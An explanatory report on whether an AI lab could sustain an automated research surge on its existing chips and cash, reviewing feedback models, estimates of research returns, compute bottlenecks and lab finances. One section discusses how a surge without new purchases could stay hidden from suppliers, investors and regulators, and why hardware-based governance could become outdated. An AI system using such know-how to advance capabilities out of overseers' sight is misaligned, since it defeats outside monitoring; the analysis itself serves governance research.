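# Whether an internal AI research surge could run on a lab's existing compute and capital

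## What it would mean to run on existing compute and capital

A research surge is a sharp acceleration of AI progress inside one company, caused by AI systems doing AI research. AI companies, or labs, already use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If that work sped up a great deal, a lab might need only the chips, electricity and cash it already controls. Or it might soon run short of one of them and have to go to a chip supplier, a utility or an investor, who would then learn something about what was happening inside the lab.

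In 2026 the subject moved from theory into company documents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in the prospectus for its stock market listing, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

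### Software progress and the loop behind a surge

A lab can improve its AI by using more or better chips, or by improving what runs on them. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, counts nearly everything except the hardware as software: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the data, the fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work in a team. Software progress is then any gain in capability or efficiency that does not come from more or better hardware.

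Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave investors a worked example in a November 2026 video transcribed by Willison (2026). Anthropic thinks in terms of effective compute:

effective compute = physical capacity × compute multipliers

Suppose a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train, and a researcher finds a 4x multiplier. The lab can now train the same model with 25 units, or use the full 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers stack, so a further 2x would let the lab train a model that would originally have needed 800 units, still without buying any chips.

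To find a multiplier, someone has to propose a change, write the code, test it, read the results, fix the bugs, and merge what works into a large training run. AI systems can take over these steps one at a time. If the newly trained model is better at them than the last one, the next round goes faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small case from April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, the case shows how agents can remove the cost of human research time but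 not the cost of compute.

Software-only acceleration is a stricter idea than a surge, because it requires software progress to keep speeding up while the stock of chips stays fixed. If a lab automated its research, jumped to five times its old pace, and then held that pace or slowly lost speed as good ideas got harder to find, it would have had a surge without software-only acceleration. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for an initial speed-up followed by a slowdown. Much of the argument in the literature is about the stricter idea, but a surge that faded after a year could still put one company far ahead.

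AI could also help design better chips or build the factories that make them, but a lab limited to its existing compute has only the software loop. The chip and factory loops depend on other companies, such as the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, and they are slower. Forethought estimates that a lab needs about three months to train a new leading model. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

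### What a lab does with its chips

A lab uses its chips mainly for four things: running experiments, often on models much smaller than the one it plans to release; doing the final training runs that produce its released models; running the AI systems that do research; and answering customers' requests. The first three are research compute, and the last is serving compute.

Final training runs make up a small part of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The percentages are shares of spending, not of calculations performed, and the two differ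 somewhat because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The estimates are also very uncertain, but only a very large error would make final runs the main research compute expense at OpenAI.

The use of chips to run AI researchers has grown quickly. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the human staff.

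Serving customers also takes a large share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving them. That would make research about 60% of the total. Epoch derived these figures from press reports, and Anthropic's revenue was then a small fraction of what it is now, so they are at best a rough guide to how the company currently divides its chips.

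None of these divisions is fixed. When OpenAI restricted work on one of its models in August 2026 for security reasons, its researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models within a week. A lab in a surge could try something similar on a larger scale and take chips from customers.

### Three meanings of "existing compute"

People who argue about whether a lab could manage on its existing compute often have different stocks of chips in mind.

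In the narrowest sense, existing compute means the chips a lab is running today. Most theoretical work assumes this because it isolates the effect of software. Even that is a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the two figures refer to roughly the same date, OpenAI was using the equivalent of two to three million H100s.

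A wider meaning also includes contracted capacity, computing power the lab has signed for, whether or not the supplier has delivered it. This makes a large difference for the largest labs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes $417 billion of Anthropic deals that start in 2026 and 2027, and another $125 billion to $150 billion that start between 2028 and 2031. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025. With commitments like these, a lab's stock of chips can grow for years without any new contracts.

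Signing a contract does not guarantee that a lab will receive the compute, though. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments in the November version of Anthropic's prospectus depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or carries a right to terminate. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A lab can also lose capacity it already uses. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which rents chips to it, on 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in early 2027.

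Other capacity would need a new contract, and the time from ordering chips to using them depends on whether a supplier has spare ones to rent or must build a data centre first. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at a price well above what it pays under multi-year deals. So a lab willing to pay more can get chips fairly soon under a new contract.

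Whether a lab could sustain a surge on existing compute can depend on whether "existing" includes compute it has contracted for but not yet received. Anthropic, for example, might be unable to sustain a surge on the chips it has but able to sustain one without ordering more, if deliveries under old contracts make up the difference. An estimate that assumes fixed hardware is therefore of little use for a lab whose hardware triples on schedule. However, large future deliveries do not help a lab whose experiments are short of chips this month.

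### Able to run, and able to pay

The technical question for each baseline is whether that many chips would be enough for the research. The financial question is whether the lab could pay for them from its cash and income, without new outside money.

A lab has to keep paying for the chips it already runs. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Customers cover that expense as long as the lab has chips to serve them. If it moves those chips to research, it loses some of the revenue but still has the expense. Contracted capacity is a further problem because many of the deals require a minimum payment even if the buyer uses less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*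 (Sebastian Herrera and Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending whatever its usage, while many of its customers can leave at little or no notice. A lab could therefore have more than enough chips on the way and still have a short runway (the time it can meet its obligations without new financing).

The amount of "existing capital," like the amount of "existing compute," depends on the date chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $131 billion on hand at Anthropic in October, before its public offering. In that offering, which closed on November 20, the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Investors who fund ordinary growth have no say over the month in which the company spends their money, so a lab that raises a great deal shortly before a surge may be able to pay for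 the surge without explaining it to anyone.

### What outsiders learn from a purchase

Whether a surge could run on existing compute and capital matters for secrecy because a lab cannot buy from outsiders or raise money from them without telling them something. A chip supplier learns how many chips the lab wants and when. An electricity seller can estimate roughly how large a site will be from a power purchase agreement, which is a long-term contract for electricity from a particular generator or supplier. A public share sale comes with a prospectus. Any of these can inform people who might object to what the lab is doing, copy it, or report it to a government or the press.

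Forlini reports that Anthropic lists as a business risk that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its compute requirements and use that in their own strategies. People outside a contract can also learn about it from company disclosures. SpaceX disclosed in its accounts that one unnamed customer had supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Denain and Wu could work out how MiniMax and Z.ai divide their research spending only because both companies had published their compute costs in order to list in Hong Kong. Because Anthropic was selling shares, investors read that it might "imminently" reach dramatic acceleration.

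A surge on chips already running would produce no such paperwork. Anthropic concedes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, either tracking who holds chips or setting thresholds for the computation in a training run. Forethought points out that rapid software progress would soon make such measures outdated, and outsiders would have to monitor a company's research and internal models instead.

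A large order in 2026 is weak evidence of a surge, because labs are already placing large orders to keep up with customer demand. A surge that required no new order could still become known, since staff can talk, a cloud provider may notice how a tenant uses its machines, and a lab may publish, as OpenAI did. But a purchase requires somebody outside the lab to agree to it, and they can ask what it is for before agreeing.

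### The main positions

Forethought thinks software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on fixed hardware once AI systems can do all of AI research. It expects limited compute for experiments and the time needed to train each new model to slow the process, but sees plausible ways around both.

Sceptics expect inputs other than research labour to run short. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports remarks by Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who points to "data and compute bottlenecks". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. OpenAI is not sceptical about automated research, but it also calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

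Anthropic's published view is that, on the most likely near-term path, AI does much of the work while people set directions and check results, so human review limits the pace. If AI systems came to build their successors by themselves, Anthropic expects available compute, or how quickly those systems found new efficiencies, to set the pace instead.

Others doubt that labs would limit themselves to their existing compute. Forethought says hardware probably will not stay constant once AI research is automated, and Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic will need more than the roughly $800 billion of compute it had committed to by October. On this view, a lab would keep buying chips during a surge whether or not the research required them.

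## How much progress software research could make on fixed hardware

Better software lets a fixed stock of chips do more research, but the next improvement is then harder to find because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Software progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

In a 2025 Forethought report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month to explain how software progress on fixed hardware could speed up or slow down. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead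 takes three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster still if the number of papers required keeps growing by the same factor. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays the same.

### The feedback equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that most later work on this question adapts. Applied to AI software, its central equation is:

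dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of software and E is the research effort going into it at that moment. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much extra effort helps when many researchers work at once. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, A^(−β) × E^λ. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as labs can hire. Once AI systems do all of it on fixed chips, E grows in step with A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. The growth rate then becomes A^(λ−β). As software improves, growth speeds up if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and slows if they are below 1.

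Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β set to 1 for simplicity, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last if r is 1.3, and about 23% longer if r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes one month in both cases, an endless series of doublings at r = 1.3 fits into about five and a third months. That is impossible, so a realistic model also needs a limit on how good software can get. At r = 0.7, software still doubles six times in just under eleven months, a 64-fold gain, but the seventh doubling takes three and a half months.

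r determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it does so also depends on the sizes of β and λ. With β at 1, an r of 1.3 requires a λ of 1.3, which would mean that researchers become more productive the more of them there are. Forethought uses values of 1 or less. With λ = 1, an r of 0.7 makes each doubling 35% longer instead of 23%. With much smaller values of both, the pace changes only slightly from one doubling to the next.

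### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before any lab automates its work, because the same equation describes research by people. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, for which Epoch AI had the best data. The efficiency of image recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Measuring research effort by the number of researchers in the field, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best solution under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, the estimate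 was about 4.

From this evidence, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. But the number of chips was growing throughout the period, which may have helped researchers find better software. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. Since that range lies on both sides of 1, they conclude only that software-only acceleration is "at least decently likely".

They also calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year before slowing substantially. By their very rough comparison, that is about as much as AI has recently gained each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. A lab whose systems can already do all of AI research could therefore stop adding chips and still progress at roughly today's pace for a year.

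### A simulation with compute held constant

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned the equation into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a lab can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check for safety or legal risks.

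Davidson and Houlden divide research effort into thinking, which grows as software improves, and experiment compute, which does not. Their central values give the two equal weight, so doubling the thinking raises research effort by only about 41%. They also assume that AI researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. As a result, 900 times as much thinking makes software progress only about 15 times as fast in their simple economic model. Surveys of AI researchers gave them estimates from 10 to 28 times. They chose a lower central estimate of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found some of the easy improvements.

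For r, they start from the image recognition estimate and adjust it in five steps.

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Labs also improve models after the main training run, for example with better prompting and tool use | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
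| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. The first adjustment, for example, doubles r. Davidson and Houlden chose 2 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. If they had used 1.7 and left the other steps alone, the final r would have been almost exactly 1. They allow for a wide range of r, from 0.4 to 3.6.

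The simulation draws each input at random from its range. The lab makes at least three years of progress within one year in 57% of runs and at least ten in 18%, which Davidson and Houlden round to 60% and 20%. They also give about a 40% chance of three years of progress within four months. A "year of progress" is the amount made in a year at the recent pace, from compute and software combined. They assume that each supplied half of recent progress, so a lab with fixed chips has to make six years' worth of software progress to gain three years overall.

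The three-year result depends much more on the initial speed-up than on later acceleration. A lab that jumped to eight times its old pace of software progress and stayed there would make eight years of software progress in a year, which amounts to four years of overall progress. To make ten years of overall progress in one year, its software progress would have to average 20 times the old pace. Davidson and Houlden think that would require r to stay high for a long time and software to have a very long way left to improve.

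At their central values, acceleration is also mild, with each doubling initially taking about 97% as long as the last. r falls as software approaches its limits, dropping below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Limits to software gains

Software gains on fixed hardware must have a limit, since no software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. They take a human lifetime of learning to involve about 10^24 calculations, and assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28. On these figures, AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing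 for uncertainty, they put the range at 100 to 1 million times.

Davidson and Houlden think AI could go well beyond that, because human learning is far from ideal. The brain receives very little data for its size. If the rules for balancing data and model size in language models also applied to brains, a lab could match a brain's performance with tens of thousands of times fewer calculations. People also spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research, and evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search. Davidson and Houlden initially put these further gains at 4 to 14 factors of ten, but lowered the top figure to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice, which brings their total to 6 to 16 factors of ten.

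Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, had put the room for improvement at 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. They used the same method but assumed that training the AI would take ten times as many calculations, and they did not lower the top of the range as far.

Even the lowest of these figures, a millionfold improvement, is far beyond anything on record. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize and Ege Erdil doubt that software-only acceleration would continue beyond a tenfold improvement.

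The exact limit matters less for whether a lab could make three years of progress in one. Recent progress has raised effective compute about tenfold a year, so three years is a thousandfold gain, well short of even the lowest limit. Ten years would be a ten-billion-fold gain, which is more than some of the simulated labs could make before reaching their limit. The result also depends on how r falls as software approaches the limit. Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. They acknowledge that returns could collapse much earlier if many improvements require huge experiments, or hold up until software is very close to the limit.

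### Time to retrain

Some software improvements help only once a lab has trained a new model with them. If leading models always took three months to train, a lab could not produce a better generation every few weeks, however fast its researchers worked.

A lab can reduce the delay from retraining models by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of training better models. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when software progress is accelerating, software typically has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Accounting for retraining raises that to six, because one doubling goes into shorter training runs. Adding retraining to the simulation changed its main probabilities by no more than two percentage points.

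Retraining causes a longer delay if full automation arrives suddenly, before labs have shortened their training runs. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson modelled a lab whose first run took 100 days and which devoted half its compute to retraining. Software progress became infinite in the model after about 16 months, compared with about 5 months without retraining. With a first run of 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time. Davidson concluded that if runs still take about three months when full automation arrives, the software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months. A lab could go faster if it found large gains that do not require retraining, such as better tools for existing models. It would go slower if it could not spread a training run over enough chips.

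### When AI does only part of the research

Both Forethought models start when AI can do all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to keep speeding up without more staff or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three numbers to be above 1:

- the return to research, which corresponds to r
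- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Data on past models give about 6.5 for the third, so the second has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each one-point gain in capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

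Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to an observed gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit, but that the true figure is rising as AI improves.

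This helps explain why their answer for today differs from Forethought's for the future. At 9% per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency now raises research effort by a bit less than 0.6 doublings. Eth and Davidson assume a full doubling because AI does all the research in their scenario. The two results are compatible if AI's contribution keeps growing.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If it does, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% and the observed 9% would be enough. But research inputs may be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are growing faster but software progress is not, the return to research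 is lower and the threshold is higher.

Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the paper's calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A shortage of data, compute or experiments could end an acceleration, but they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

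Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions a different part of the standard equation, its treatment of research effort as a single quantity. This treatment implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

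His model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The human staff and the stock of chips stay fixed. If only efficiency improves, AI keeps getting faster at its own tasks, but the research is still limited by how quickly people do the rest. Improving only capabilityVspreads the same chips over more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and software-only acceleration requires both values to be above 1.

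Tadepalli puts the figure for efficiency at 1.07. He estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. His estimate for capability, 3.45, relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could previously do.

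Tadepalli then tried 200,000 combinations of values from the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, though he warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of cases. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. At his central estimate, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would prevent acceleration.

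This model is better than Forethought's at describing a lab that still depends on its human staff, but it omits some of the constraints on a lab with fixed chips. It includes the compute used to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments and training runs. In the model, people also always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe full automation.

### Doubts about the estimates of r

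Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, Cunningham and colleagues' is 1, and Tadepalli's is 1.07. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use overlapping data on algorithmic efficiency and the growth of labs. Since 1 is the dividing line, a small error in any of them could change the answer.

The estimates may not measure the right thing. Counting researchers ignores changes in how good they are, and most of the data concern the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute needed to run one. Davidson and Houlden checked this by counting only gains in running efficiency, not in capability. They got an r between 1 and 2 and took it as support for their view. But they did not apply the two reductions for fixed hardware that cut their main estimate from 4 to 1.7. The same reductions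 would bring this figure below 1.

Many past improvements worked well only on larger training runs, which is a more serious problem for a lab that adds no chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that 2,700-fold of this came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, leaving only about 2.6-fold from changes that help at any size. If software on fixed hardware improved only at that slower rate, Tadepalli's r for efficiency would be about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops rising once better algorithms outgrow the available training compute.

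An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic for a leading lab, though. Such a lab already has a lot of hardware and can keep looking for algorithms that work well at that scale. It would miss only the improvements that need still larger runs. Davidson and Houlden try to allow for this by using a measure of image recognition that holds performance fixed. On that measure, efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9, so they lower r from 3 to 1.7. It is unclear whether the same correction is right for today's language models.

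Data could also run short. Labs now improve their training data partly by paying human experts, who cannot supply examples of work better than their own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress includes learning the same thing from less data, and that AI systems can produce better data themselves. Labs already do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns from those that score well. Forethought expects the need for better data to slow an acceleration without stopping it. The argument is most convincing for work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, where Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first. It is less convincing for judging which research ideas are worth pursuing.

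The remaining objection is that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from running more experiments, since labs also gained chips in the years these estimates cover. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can substitute for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Davidson and Houlden add that the most important experiments are about as large as a leading training run, and that more chips did not let labs run more of them because leading runs grew too. They therefore lower r only from 4 to 3. That small reduction depends on their assumption that more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If it cannot, extra AI researchers would spend much of their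 time waiting for results.

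## Whether experiments would run short of compute

Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea for a better training method works until they test it, which takes chips. Suppose a lab replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AI systems and adds no hardware. The AI systems produce far more ideas and code each one in minutes, but the chips can run only so many tests. The lab can cut waste from its experiments for a while. After that, its progress depends on how many experiments the chips can run, and each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

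Tom Davidson considers a shortage of compute for experiments the best objection to software-only acceleration, but he does not find it persuasive (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, 2025).

### How a shortage of compute limits the pace

Economists use a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function to describe how well one input can stand in for another:

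Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and a shortage of compute limits what extra labour can do.

If K, L and Y are all set to 1 for a lab today and L then grows while K stays fixed, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero. The labour term drops out of the formula, so the pace cannot exceed a^(1/ρ) × K, however much labour is added. If a is 0.5, this ceiling is 2 times today's pace at ρ = −1, about 5.7 times at −0.4, and 32 times at −0.2.

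| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI's researchers used the −0.4 case to argue against software-only acceleration. That value comes from a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. As Davidson understands it, economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

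A ceiling of 5.7 would be a serious obstacle to a surge on existing chips. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a lab with fixed hardware has to make six years' worth of software progress in a year to achieve three years' worth of overall progress. With ρ at −0.4, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would fall just short of that, even if ideas never got harder to find. With ρ at −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour would initially raise the lab's pace to ten times its old level. These values of ρ correspond to a σ of 0.71 and 0.83, and the gap between them is smaller than the spread of economists' estimates for ordinary industries.

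The result also depends on a, the weight given to compute. Davidson treats a as less important than ρ and sets it at 0.5 throughout, but lowering it to one third raises the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to about 16.

### Estimates from the labs' own spending

Estimates of σ from manufacturing may not apply to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ directly from data on AI companies. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

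Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from prices. Over the decade, a calculation on a chip became much cheaper while researchers did not. A lab minimising costs should shift towards the cheaper input, and the size of the shift indicates how easily that input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and labs respond by using 1% more compute per employee, σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu found a much larger response, a σ of 2.58. If that is right, labour can readily replace compute, and a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research output.

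They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's leading training runs, and not just calculations. They define the number of these experiments as:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x is how many times smaller than a leading run an experiment can be and still be just as informative. If a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000. Leading runs grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they had no good substitute for it. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless labs also run more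 large experiments.

The two versions use the same labs, years and prices. They give opposite answers because one counts calculations, which became cheaper, and the other counts large experiments, which became more expensive.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by lab and year, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year, which keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

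In the second version, Whitfill and Wu use training compute to help explain research compute per employee, but they calculate research compute by dividing training compute by three. Once they hold training compute constant, research compute per employee can vary only with headcount. The −0.10 therefore measures how headcount moved with prices and gives no independent information about experiments. Adding training compute also changes the result a lot, which they count against the first version. But because they calculated research compute from training compute, this could happen even if the first version were correct.

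The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor, and the compute prices require guesses about which chips each lab used. When Whitfill and Wu kept only the years from 2020, the first estimate fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1, although they describe these results as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace, and an estimate one standard error lower implies a ceiling of about 14 times.

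Whitfill and Wu are more convincing on why σ matters. They show that if σ is below 1, software progress on fixed chips can keep accelerating without limit only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, human researchers could have set off an acceleration without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Their proof assumes that better software does not increase the effective supply of experiment compute, an assumption Davidson disputes.

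### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson first replies that the manufacturing estimates describe a different situation. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a surge could increase labour thousands of times over. They also tend to measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, economies behave as though ρ were close to 0. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms find new ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make that adjustment in days or weeks.

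This is a good reason to put little weight on −0.4, but it does not show that the true figure is higher. A lab can reorganise its research around plentiful labour only if there are ways to learn about AI that use little compute. Davidson proposes three: smaller experiments, better choice of experiments, and runs that need less compute as software becomes more efficient.

#### Smaller experiments

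Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, which could save a lot of compute. For each final training run in 2024, the rest of OpenAI's research compute spending could have paid for about nine experiments of the same size, 900 at a hundredth of the size, or 9,000 at a thousandth.

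But a lab that can learn from runs a thousandth of full size already has the benefit of smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, a fixed x raises the number of useful experiments once and doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating. Smaller experiments can remove the compute limit only if x keeps rising, so that each generation of AI researchers can learn from smaller runs than the generation before.

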